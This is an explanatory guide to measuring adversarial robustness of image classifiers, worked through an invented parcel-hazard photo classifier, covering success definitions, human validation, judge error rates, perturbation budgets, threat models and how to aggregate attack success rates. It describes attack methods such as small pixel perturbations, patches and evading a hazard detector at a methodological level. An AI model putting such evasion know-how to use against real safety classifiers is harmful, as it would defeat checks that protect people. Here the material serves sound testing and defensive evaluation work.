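An attack on one input should count as a success if the classifier's output differs from the altered input's true label, because only this definition ensures that every success is a classifier error. Comparing the output with the original input's true label, or with the classifier's output on the original, gives the same result if the classifier labeled the original correctly and no allowed change can alter the true label.

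Changing an input can change its true answer. Suppose the inputs are strings of zeros and ones, and the true answer is "yes" if certain positions all hold a 1 and "no" otherwise. Changing one of those 1s to a 0 turns the true answer from "yes" to "no", and a perfect classifier changes its answer too. A tester who compares the new answer with the old prediction, or with the original input's true label, would wrongly record a successful attack.

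*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that testers usually have no labels for altered inputs, so the definition that Diochnos and colleagues prefer typically can't be measured. As a compromise, the parcel team's script can use the original photo's label while people check a share of the altered photos.

The test also needs a definition of "true". If a sender paints out the diamond completely, a person looking at the photo would also say "no hazard", although the box still holds petrol. The sender has cheated the company, but a better photo classifier couldn't have prevented it. For this test, y is therefore what a careful person would read from the photo. What a sender could do with a photo of a different box is a question about the whole system.

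#### Small changes that people notice

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) challenged the assumption by looking for small changes that alter what people see but not the classifier's answer. Their program took a handwritten digit from MNIST, found the most similar training image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and used the differences between the two images to alter the first. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit on how much an image could change.

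Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people chose the same new digit.

| Change allowed | Made by | Label changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| A few pixels, by any amount | program | 55% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | program | 21% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | program | 37% |
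| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | hand | 88% |

In the successful cases with few pixels, the median number changed was 25 out of 784.

They also tried these images on a classifier with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could move it off the correct label. On the program's 100 images at that limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time, which a script would record as near-perfect resistance. But it agreed with what people saw on only 63% of those images (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label, which was no longer the right answer for many of these images.

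#### Do ordinary attacks do this by accident?

Tramèr and colleagues built their images to change the correct label, whereas an ordinary attack only looks for a wrong output. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked whether ordinary attacks also change the correct label. They used CIFAR-10 and let the attack change each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. Their network, trained on attacked images, set a record at the time by classifying 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly under attack.

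The network misclassified 2,629 images after the attack. It misclassified 6.32% of the test images even without an attack, so around 630 of the 2,629 were ordinary errors. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, labelled the attacked versions. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four gave the correct label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 28% of the network's apparent failures. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. The others no longer showed any clear object.

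This study is small, and its labellers belonged to the team that ran it. The estimate that people would score 90.46% on the whole attacked test set also assumes that they would correctly read all 7,371 images that the network got right, which nobody asked them to label. Still, every labeller did at least 21% worse on the attacked images than on the same images unaltered, so the attack clearly made them harder for people as well.

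Removing the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The corrected score may be too high, because an attack that ended on an unreadable image might have found a readable one that also fooled the network if its designers had made it avoid unreadable images.

More recent results suggest that whether an altered input keeps its original label depends on the attack. For *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified photos altered by an attack that uses geometric masks, 25 at each level of difficulty. They scored above 93% at every level, while some of the models often did much worse from the easy level on. The original labels therefore still applied, and the models' mistakes were real errors.

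The attacked model's score is not enough to show that the target object has appeared in an altered image. In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, Yang and Zhou (2026) attacked six models that match images to text, altering each image so that the model would rate it as more similar to a chosen word. They then used a separately trained classifier to measure how much evidence of the object named by that word appeared in the altered images. For calibration, they gave this classifier images blended half and half with a real photo of the object. None of the attacks reached the average level of evidence in those blends, although three came close enough that Yang and Zhou draw no firm conclusion about them. Using a stronger standard attack raised the attacked model's similarity score from 0.49 to as much as 0.63, but the separate classifier detected no more of the object than before.

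They found considerably more evidence of the object in images made against models with adversarial training than in those made against ordinary models. At the smallest budget, 4 levels out of 255, they found almost none for any model. They used a machine as the judge and treat human perception as a separate question. But Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were also easier to fool with images made against a robust network. A team should probably expect more invalid successes as its classifier improves and as the budget grows.

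### The script as an imperfect judge

Wrong stored labels, unrounded pixels and unreadable photos all make the script record a success where there was none. The script can also miss a real one, for instance if the app returns "unreadable" and the sorting machine treats that as "no hazard". Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors when each input gets one attempt and the error rates are constant:

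$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured rate}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

The left side is the measured rate the team would get on average over many repetitions of the test. On the right, α is the true probability that the attack succeeds on an input. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the script records as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all other inputs that the script wrongly records as successes.

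Suppose the true rate is 3%, TPR is 95% and FPR is 2% (invented figures). Then

$$0.95\times 0.03+0.02\times 0.97=0.0285+0.0194\approx 0.048.$$

On 1,000 photos, the script would record about 48 successes, of which 19 or 20 are false. The company would measure a success rate of 4.8% against a pass mark of 5%, although the true rate is 3%. False positives cause most of the error because they come from the 97% of photos on which the attack failed. Halving the FPR to 1% would lower the measured rate to 3.8%, whereas increasing the TPR to 100% would raise it by only 0.15 points.

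If the team knows both error rates, it can turn the formula around:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{measured rate}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

With these error rates, a measured 5% corresponds to a true rate of about 3.2%. The correction depends on accurate estimates of TPR and FPR, and when the success rate is low, a small error in FPR changes the corrected rate a lot.

In the CIFAR-10 study, the measured misclassification rate was 26.3%. If the labellers' verdicts are right and the automatic check missed nothing, the true rate was 1,902 in 10,000, or 19.0%, and the false positive rate was 727 out of 8,098, or 9%.

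An error rate that differs between systems can also distort a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two language models that attackers can fool equally often, on 50% of requests. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the average success rate it reports is 60% for one and 46% for the other. A TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% would produce the 60%, and a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% would produce the 46%. The parcel company could have the same problem if version 2 of its classifier has had adversarial training and version 1 has not. A larger share of the claimed successes against version 2 might then be photos that people can't read either, so the script would understate the improvement.

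#### When people have to look

People should review the claimed successes whenever false ones could change the verdict. With 48 claimed successes in 1,000 photos and a pass mark of 5%, the team should review all 48, which takes perhaps an hour. If the reviewers make no mistakes, about 28 or 29 will stand. That rate is just under the true 3% because the review cannot recover successes that the script missed. Checking a sample of the claimed failures would rarely find the missed successes, since there are only one or two among more than 950. An easier way to check whether the script misses successes is to run it on a few dozen cases whose correct result the team already knows.

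If the script counts 400 successes in 1,000 attempts, the system fails even if half of them are false, so checking a random sample by hand is enough. When a single photo is offered as proof that the classifier can fail, a person must always check it, because the proof depends on that one verdict.

The reviewers should not know which photos the team has altered, so the team should mix in unaltered ones, as Tramèr and colleagues did. Reviewers should be able to answer "cannot tell" and take as long as they like, because some altered images fool people only when time is short. The team also has to decide in advance how many reviewers must agree. Requiring agreement from 70% of forty people is sensible for a research study, but a company with three reviewers will probably settle for two.

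## How much change the attacker is allowed

The success condition requires the change to a photo to stay within the budget, d(x, x′) ≤ ε, but the parcel team's draft doesn't specify the distance d or the limit ε. These two choices alone can determine the verdict. An attacker might fool a classifier on hardly any photos when allowed to change each pixel by one grey level, but on all of them when allowed a hundred.

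### Three ways to measure a change

Take a grey image of four pixels, and suppose an attack changes their values by +3, 0, −4 and 0 levels. The L0 distance counts the values that changed, which is 2. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(3² + 4²) = 5. The L∞ distance is the largest single change, 4. If δᵢ is the change to value i, then

$$\|\delta\|_0=\#\{i:\delta_i\neq 0\},\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

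Researchers call these measures Lp norms. Some attacks use a fourth, L1, which adds up the sizes of the changes.

| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3, 0, −4, 0 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| +4, −4, +4, +4 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 0, 0, +8, 0 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The last two changes have the same L2 distance, but an L∞ budget of 4 allows only the change to all four pixels, while an L0 budget of 1 allows only the change to one pixel. Each norm therefore describes a different attacker. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) contrasts an attack with printed glasses frames, which changes a few pixels a lot, with its own attack, which may change every pixel but only slightly. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues) reports that most attacks now optimise L0, L2 or L∞, although researchers disagree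 about whether these distances are meaningful, even for images.

### What 8/255 permits and where it comes from

A colour photo has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to 8 levels in either direction. A value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and a value of 3 can fall no lower than 0. Dividing by 255 converts the limit to the 0-to-1 scale that most attack programs use, where it is about 0.031.

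Kurakin and colleagues tried limits from 2 to 128 levels on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photos. They kept their later experiments at 16 or below because people saw such changes as slight noise or didn't notice them, and the attacks still caused many errors. A year later Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks on attacked CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 8. They gave no reason for that number, but other researchers kept using it.

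*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public ranking of defended models that limits changes to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. These limits come from the literature and assume that changes within them should not alter the true label. *SORA* (2026) also uses 8/255 for most of its image datasets, "similar to all previous works", but lowers it to 3/255 for greyscale tissue images to avoid accidentally changing their true labels.

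The custom is useful mainly for comparing models and is weak evidence of what a person would notice. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses example images to argue that changes to CIFAR-10 images become visible at 16 levels and that people can no longer recognize the object at 30. But Bartoldson and colleagues found unreadable images at 8. The contents of a photo matter too. If a faded diamond printed on cardboard differs from the cardboard by only 16 levels, an attacker with a budget of 8 can raise one and lower the other until the diamond vanishes.

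Some researchers choose a budget based on how often the attack succeeds. *CausAdv* (2024), which tests a way to detect adversarial examples, uses 24 levels on CIFAR-10 "to achieve a meaningful attack rate". This is understandable because the study needs successful attacks to detect. Choosing the budget this way for a pass-or-fail test would be circular, since the team could get almost any attack rate it wanted by adjusting the budget.

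### Mistakes of conversion

If an attacker changes every value by 8/255, the L2 distance is 8/255 times the square root of the number of values. An image of 32 by 32 colour pixels has 3,072 values, and one of 224 by 224 has 150,528, so the distances are

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3{,}072}\approx 1.74 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{8}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 12.2.$$

An L2 budget therefore means little without the size of the image. If a tester applies the small images' budget of 1.74 to the large ones, an attacker who spreads the change evenly can change each value by about 1.1 levels.

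The two kinds of budget also allow different sets of changes. Croce and colleagues use an L2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 in a separate ranking. This limit allows a change of 2.3 levels per value if the change is spread evenly, far below the 8 allowed by the L-infinity limit, but 127 levels if it is concentrated on a single value. A model can do well under one limit and badly under the other.

*Tropical Decision Boundaries for Neural Networks Are Robust Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses an L∞ limit of 4/255 and an L2 limit of 0.87 for CIFAR-10. Although 4/255 × √3,072 is 0.87, the L2 limit allows more, because the attacker can make every change that the L∞ limit permits and can also concentrate the whole change in a few pixels.

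Units cause a cruder error. Many programs subtract the average from the pixel values and divide by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are, before the network receives them. Subtraction doesn't affect the difference between two images, but division does. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a change of 8/255 becomes

$$\frac{8/255}{0.25}\approx 0.125.$$

If the tester enters 0.031 into an attack program that works on these rescaled values, the attacker can change each pixel by only 2 grey levels instead of 8, and the classifier looks robust because the attack was weaker than intended. Entering 8 into a program that expects values from 0 to 1 removes the limit.

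Published numbers can be ambiguous in the same way. *Vulnerability Under Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) divides CIFAR-10 values by standard deviations of about 0.20 and gives two of its training budgets as 0.05 and 0.02 without naming the scale. A budget of 0.05 is about 13 grey levels if it applies to values from 0 to 1, but about 2.6 if it applies to the rescaled values. The parcel team can avoid this problem by comparing the saved original with the saved altered file and reporting the largest difference in grey levels.

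### Budgets that cannot mean anything

An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can turn any image into the same plain grey one, because every pixel value lies between 0 and 1 and is therefore within 0.5 of the middle. Whatever label a classifier gives that grey image is right for only one class. With ten equally common classes, no classifier can exceed 10% accuracy against this attacker.

People have nonetheless reported higher scores. Mądry and colleagues point out that Shaham, Yamada and Negahban claimed 70% accuracy in 2015 at a budget of 0.7, but their test used a weak one-step attack that failed to produce the grey image. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an attempt to retrain Mądry's digit classifier at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0. The retraining failed at budgets above 0.3, and it could not have worked at 0.5 or above.

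An L∞ budget can be too large to be meaningful well below 0.5. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read handwritten digits under noise of 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. The digits probably stay readable because they are nearly pure black and white. L2 budgets have a comparable upper limit. The median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image of a different digit is below 9, so it can't be true that fooling a digit classifier typically takes a larger change than that. An L∞ budget can also be too small, since one below 1/255 permits no change in an ordinary 8-bit file.

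### A fixed budget or the smallest change

So far the team has fixed the budget and counted how many photos the attacker can get past the classifier within it. A tester can instead look for the smallest change that succeeds on each photo. In an invented run on ten photos, the smallest successful L∞ changes are 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 9, 12, 14 and 20 grey levels. The attack therefore succeeds on four photos at ε = 4, six at ε = 8 and nine at ε = 16.

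Plotting these shares against ε gives the curve of success rate against budget. If r(x) is the size of the smallest successful change to photo x, the curve's height at ε is the share of photos with r(x) ≤ ε. A photo the classifier already gets wrong in the relevant way has r(x) = 0, so the curve can start above zero.

The median distance is where the curve reaches 50%, here 5.5 levels. The mean is 7.4. If the most resistant photo had needed 100 levels instead of 20, the mean would have risen to 15.4 and the median would not have changed. Neither number shows that the attack succeeded on one photo with a change of only one level, which may be what the company most needs to know.

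Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance when an attack has no limit on the size of the change, because such an attack should eventually succeed on every input, which makes its success rate uninformative. Some attack programs search for the smallest change, so the tester only has to sort the distances to draw the curve. Others look for the most damaging change within a given limit, so the tester has to run them again at each limit or search for the smallest limit that works on each photo. In both cases the program reports the smallest change it found, and a better program might find a smaller one. The curve can also expose a faulty attack, as discussed later.

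#### When two curves cross

Suppose the parcel company has to choose between two classifiers, and the team measures these invented attack success rates:

| ε in grey levels | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 3% | 14% | 60% |
| Model B | 4% | 6% | 9% | 22% |

At ε = 4 and a pass mark of 5%, model A passes and model B fails. At ε = 8 both fail, but B looks clearly better. Both tests are correct because A resists tiny changes but does badly under larger ones, while B is easily fooled on a few photos but otherwise robust.

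*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that networks trained on attacks of one fixed size became robust only to that size, and recommends varying it during training. The digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, trained with a limit of 0.3, lost accuracy sharply just beyond that value. Which attack is stronger can also depend on the limit. In the ImageNet experiments of Kurakin and colleagues, a many-step attack did more damage than a one-step attack at limits below 48 levels. Above that, the many-step attack stopped improving, while the one-step attack kept degrading the images until even people could not recognise them.

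Summarising the whole curve in a single number still requires choosing a maximum budget. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* measures the area under a curve of accuracy against budget, and it reports results for upper limits of both 16 and 30. In the invented example, A has the larger area up to 4 levels, but B has the larger area up to 16. The company should probably prefer B, because nobody compares a sender's upload with an original, so a smuggler has no reason to stop at 4 levels.

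### The argument for tests with a norm

If the smuggler has no reason to stop at 4 levels, there is no obvious reason to stop at 8 either. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits of this kind don't match real threats well, and defend them anyway. Their argument, with one step filled in, runs as follows:

1. A claim of robustness must be open to refutation, so it needs an exact rule for which changes count.
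2. A norm supplies one. Any two testers will agree on whether a change is within 8/255, and the resulting measure of robustness is, in principle, computable.
3. A small enough change leaves the true label as it was, so a wrong answer is the classifier's error.
4. A real attacker can usually make these small changes and many others besides.
5. So a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against real attackers too, whereas one that passes may still fail against them.

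Croce and colleagues likewise call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient.

The faded diamond shows that the third premise is less reliable than it looks, but people can check the images. The fourth premise holds for the parcel app because the sender sets the pixels directly, but it can fail for software that monitors network traffic for intrusions. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that the measurements such software uses are tightly linked, so an attacker often can't change them one by one, as they could with pixels in an image. In that case, a failure under a norm proves much less.

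### What real attackers do

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined what more than fifty papers on defences assumed about the attacker. Nearly all the papers assumed that the attacker is given a randomly chosen input and may make only a small change to it, as measured by some norm. The closest real situation would be one where the altered input must be indistinguishable from the original, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing example of a product or service where an attacker faced that requirement.

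The attackers they did find had other constraints. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but can visibly crop the picture or add a wide border because viewers don't mind. A spammer can compose an image from scratch as long as it carries the advertisement. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any weather.

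A small norm is also a poor test of whether people will notice a change. If an attacker shifts a photo one pixel to the left, hardly anyone will see the difference, but along a sharp edge between black and white, some pixel values jump from 0 to 255, the largest possible L∞ change.

They also describe an attacker who alters nothing and submits ordinary inputs until the classifier makes a mistake. If the parcel classifier misreads 1% of unaltered photos of flammable diamonds as "no hazard" (an invented figure), a sender who takes twenty photos and keeps the best has up to an 18% chance of having it misread, assuming the errors are independent. Some defences make a classifier less accurate on unaltered inputs, which helps this attacker.

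Gilmer and colleagues tested the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, then the best available under an L∞ limit of 0.3. When an attacker could change the background without limit but not the digit, accuracy fell to 0%. In another attack, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle, without access to the model's weights, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) found no incident caused by adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They also ran what seems to be the phishing study described in the NIST taxonomy, although they count 9,000 uncertain samples in July 2022 alone and the taxonomy counts 4,600. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data, and others used tricks known for decades.

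They also criticize how the attacker's effort is measured. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last. The query counts left out human time, which none of the 88 research papers they reviewed had measured. A limit on pixel changes leaves it out too, since it treats easy and hard changes of the same size alike.

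#### Replies

The evidence from the field is incomplete. The phishing pages came from cases in which the detector was uncertain, so they would not include pages from an attacker who keeps going until the detector is confidently wrong. An incident database also contains only what somebody noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues say that they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

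Attackers may also search for small changes without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they could try random alterations and keep the best, a strategy much like that of its gradient attack. A norm-bounded test can therefore be relevant even if real attackers don't compute gradients, though it would be irrelevant if they didn't make small changes.

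Goodfellow, who helped start this line of research, co-authored the critique but disagrees with part of it. He argues that errors matter more for security when they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, and that small changes found with a gradient produce errors of this kind. How much accuracy to give up for protection depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison reproduced in the paper, a defended model beats an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time.

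Critics have good reason to doubt that a solution for small changes would carry over to larger ones. Goodfellow and colleagues meant the norm as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and by 2018 the best solutions to it did not seem to carry over. The toy problem has also turned out to be hard. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call progress on it slow after a decade of research, and argue that the newer problems with language models are even less clearly defined. That favours keeping at least one test with an exact limit on the change.

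The parcel company can settle the dispute more easily than the field can. If the classifier fails at 8/255, a sender with the right tools can exploit it, so the company has to act. But the company won't know from a pass how the classifier handles a photo with a line drawn across it.

### Limits other than distance

A test can define the allowed changes without a norm. For rotations and shifts, the budget is a range of angles and distances. If the parcel team allows up to 10 degrees and up to 5 pixels in each direction, in whole steps, there are 21 × 11 × 11 = 2,541 versions of each photo, and a computer can try them all. Carlini and colleagues recommend this kind of test for defences that claim general robustness, partly because it doesn't rely on gradients, which a defence could make useless.

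A patch is a small area that the attacker may fill with anything, like a sticker. Its budget limits its area and where it can go. A square of 20 by 20 pixels covers 0.8% of a 224 by 224 photo, which is a small change in L0. But an L0 budget of 400 pixels would also let the attacker scatter the changed pixels over the whole picture, which a sticker can't do. The rule about position has to keep the patch off the diamond, or the attacker could just cover the diamond. Patches that must survive printing and photographing are a separate case.

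Distance is nearly useless for limiting changes to computer programs. Changing a single byte can stop a program from running, while a virus that encrypts most of its own code can change nearly every byte and still do the same damage. The attacker has to preserve the program's function, so a tester should replace d(x, x′) ≤ ε with a check that runs the altered program in an isolated environment and confirms that it still does its harmful work. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware writers would restrict themselves to a few changes in the features a detector measures. In their PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues compromised by limiting the number of additions and banning removals.

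### Budgets closer to what people see

For images, researchers have tried to develop numerical distances that match human perception better than L2 does. Learned distances such as LPIPS and DISTS compare the responses two images produce inside a trained neural network, so a one-pixel shift should count for less than it does in L2. However, an attacker might also fool the network used to measure the distance.

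*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) combines two limits instead. An L1 budget caps the total change, but an attacker can concentrate it in a few glaring pixels. With a budget of 4 on a scale from 0 to 1, four values could go from black to full brightness. Adding a cap of 32/255 per value forces the attacker to spread the same total over at least 32 values. On CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, all six combinations of model and attack still met the study's criterion of 95% retained success at that cap or a tighter one, so these attacks hardly needed the glaring pixels. The study also compares the shape of the changes with two learned distances, LPIPS and DISTS, on ImageNet, but only to describe successful attacks, and agreement with a learned distance is not the same as agreement with people.

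The parcel team could also base the budget on human judgement, by raising ε on a separate set of photos until reviewers start to misread the diamonds and then choosing a value safely below that. The team settles on L∞ with ε = 8/255 for the verdict, provided that reviewers can still read the photos at that limit, and will also report the rates at 2, 4 and 16 levels. L∞ has a practical advantage because the app shrinks uploads by averaging neighbouring pixels. Changes of at most 8 levels still average to at most 8, whereas the meaning of an L2 budget would depend on the resolution of the sender's phone. Rotations and stickers have separate test cases.

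## Turning single successes into a rate

The parcel team's draft test case gives one result per photo but doesn't specify the denominator for a success rate. The choice matters because the same results can produce a rate of 38%, 40%, 43%, 50% or 80%, all arithmetically correct.

All five come from one invented run on 1,000 photos of all kinds of parcels, most of them harmless. Any wrong label counts as an error. The classifier labels 950 of the unaltered photos correctly. The team then attacks those 950, and the classifier mislabels 380 of them.

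### Four rates and how they fit together

Let n be the number of photos, c the number that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, and k the number of those that the attack flips to a wrong label. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\frac{c}{n},\qquad \text{attack success rate}=\frac{k}{c},$$

$$\text{misclassification rate under attack}=\frac{(n-c)+k}{n},\qquad \text{robust accuracy}=\frac{c-k}{n}.$$

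| Rate | Photos counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 950 of 1,000 | 95% |
| Attack success rate | 380 of 950 | 40% |
| Misclassification rate under attack | 50 + 380 of 1,000 | 43% |
| Robust accuracy | 570 of 1,000 | 57% |

The attack success rate is the only one of the four that leaves out the 50 photos the classifier got wrong by itself. To connect it with the others, write C for clean accuracy and S for the attack success rate. The attack flips a share S of the correct photos, and these make up a share C of all photos, so it adds C × S to the errors that were already there:

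$$\text{misclassification rate under attack}=(1-C)+C\times S.$$

In this example, the error rate under attack is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.43. Robust accuracy is the remainder, C × (1 − S), where C is clean accuracy and S is the attack success rate, which gives 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. Subtracting the attack success rate from 100% gives 60%, which is three points too high.

The formula assumes that photos the classifier already gets wrong stay wrong. This can fail if the team's program alters all 1,000 photos, because a change may accidentally correct a wrong label. If that happened to 5 of the 50 photos initially misclassified, the misclassification rate would be 42.5%. A sensible attacker would leave all 50 unaltered, and testers can do the same. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, attack only images that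 the network already classifies correctly.

Published papers calculate "success rate" in different ways. *SoundBreak* (2026), which attacks models that take in sound, pictures and text, divides by the number of inputs the model got right before the attack, so that its ordinary errors don't inflate the result. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), which attacks software that recognises radio devices by their signals, divides by all test signals and counts every wrong label. On the parcel photos, the first definition gives 40% and the second 43%. The second paper's formula for targeted attacks counts every signal that ends up with the attacker's chosen label. Taken literally, with "no hazard" as the chosen label, it would count every harmless parcel that the classifier correctly labels "no hazard".

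Subtracting one rate from another can go wrong in the same way. The HEART library's documentation suggests measuring robustness by the drop from clean accuracy to accuracy under attack, and it allows accuracy under attack to be computed over either all samples or only the originally correct ones. With all samples, the drop is 95 − 57 = 38 points, which is the share of all photos that the attack flipped. With only the correct ones, it is 95 − 60 = 35 points, which isn't a share of any set of photos because the 95% is out of 1,000 photos and the 60% is out of 950.

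### Ordinary errors and the pass mark

Suppose a test plan's only criterion is that the system fails if its misclassification rate is above 5%. The parcel classifier gets exactly 5% of the photos wrong without an attack, so it fails if the attack works on even one photo out of 950. If the limit were 4%, it would fail even without an attack.

A looser limit has the same problem. With a limit of 10%, a classifier with a clean error of 9% fails if the attack flips more than 1.1% of the photos it had right (1/91), while one with a clean error of 1% can lose up to 9.1% of them (9/99). Readers can't tell from the 10% limit alone that the plan sets very different standards of resistance for the two classifiers.

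Replacing the misclassification rate with the attack success rate solves that problem but makes a bad classifier look good. Suppose a rival classifier has a clean accuracy of 70% and an attack success rate of 20%. It seems twice as robust as the parcel company's classifier, but its robust accuracy is 0.70 × 0.80 = 56%, one percentage point lower than the parcel company's. The rival gets fewer photos right to begin with, and those are probably the easy ones.

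Fenaux and Kerschbaum worry about a related distortion when researchers rank attacks. A success rate that includes ordinary errors flatters an attack that someone tried on a poor model. They propose a correction that uses the benign rate, meaning the rate of "successes" on unaltered inputs:

$$\text{relative performance score}=(\text{rate under attack})^2-(\text{benign rate})^2.$$

The score runs from −1 to 1 and is negative if the attack does worse than no attack. For the parcel run it is 0.43² − 0.05² ≈ 0.18. In one of their own cases, an attack on Inception-v3, a network that classifies everyday photos, had a success rate of 45.4%. The benign rate was 23.81%, so more than half of the apparent success would have occurred without an attack, and the score is 0.149. If the images misclassified before the attack stayed misclassified, the identity gives an attack success rate of (45.4 − 23.8)/76.2,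 or about 28%.

The correction does what it should in that case, but the score is hard to interpret. It equals the difference between the two rates multiplied by their sum, so it isn't a share of photos. An attack that raises a poor classifier's error from 40% to 58.5% also scores 0.18, although it flips only 31% of the photos that classifier had right, against 40% in the parcel run. The correction also works only if the rate under attack includes ordinary errors. If the published 45.4% already excludes them, Fenaux and Kerschbaum corrected for them twice. They took the benign rate for this attack from a paper about a different attack, so a reader can't easily rule out a double correction. A company that wants to know what to fix is probably better off with the clean error and the attack success rate side by side.

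#### The denominator for the parcel test

The team's test case counts only one kind of error, a flammable diamond labeled "no hazard", so the identity needs a small change. Let h be the share of photos of flammable diamonds that the classifier labels "no hazard" before the attack, and let T be the share of the remaining photos that the attack causes it to label "no hazard". The share labeled "no hazard" after the attack is h + (1 − h) × T.

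In another invented example, the classifier labels 96 of 100 such photos correctly, three as "corrosive" and one as "no hazard". The attack changes the label to "no hazard" for seven of the 96 and two of the three, so T is 9/99 and the final share labeled "no hazard" is 10 in 100. The usual attack success rate would be 7 in 96, or 7.3%, because it excludes the photos first labeled "corrosive".

The team uses all photos of flammable diamonds as the denominator, because its hypothesis was about all of them and petrol in ordinary freight is equally dangerous whether or not a smuggler put it there. It will report the 1% from before the attack next to the 10%, so that readers don't attribute the classifier's own errors to the attacker.

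### Several attacks on the same photos

The team now tries a second attack on the 950 photos and flips 285 of them, or 30%. The first attack had already flipped 190 of those. Together the two attacks flip

$$380+285-190=475$$

photos, which is 50% of 950. The misclassification rate rises to 52.5% and robust accuracy falls to 47.5%. A report that gives only the stronger attack's 40% understates the danger, and one that averages the two attacks and gives 35% understates it further.

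The rule is to take the worst result for each photo first and only then the average over photos. If s is 1 when attack a flips photo x and 0 otherwise, the team should report

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\max_{a}\,s(a,x_i)\qquad\text{and not}\qquad\max_{a}\,\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}s(a,x_i).$$

This matches what a well-informed smuggler would do. Someone with a copy of the model can try both attacks on a photo before uploading whichever version works. A smuggler who has no copy and can upload only once has to pick an attack blindly, so the 40% would be the better estimate for that attacker.

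The two separate rates aren't enough to calculate the combined rate. Depending on the overlap, attacks that flip 380 and 285 photos could together flip anywhere from 380 (40%) to 665 (70%). If their successes were unrelated, they would share about 114 photos and together flip 58%. The actual overlap of 190 suggests that some photos are easy for both methods to flip. The log of every attempt is worth keeping because the team needs it to calculate the combined rate.

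Separate rates can also fail to show which of two versions of the classifier is better. Suppose each attack succeeds on 35% of the photos that version 2 classifies correctly. Version 2 then does better than version 1 against the first attack and worse against the second. Its combined rate could be anywhere from 35% to 70%, so it could be better or worse overall than version 1, whose combined rate is 50%.

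Adding another attack can only raise the combined rate or leave it unchanged. Running two attacks on version 1 and ten on version 2 therefore biases the comparison against version 2, so a fair comparison needs equal effort on both versions. Every attack also has to stay within the same perturbation budget, because one attack with a larger ε could supply most of the successes in the combined rate.

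### Averages over classes

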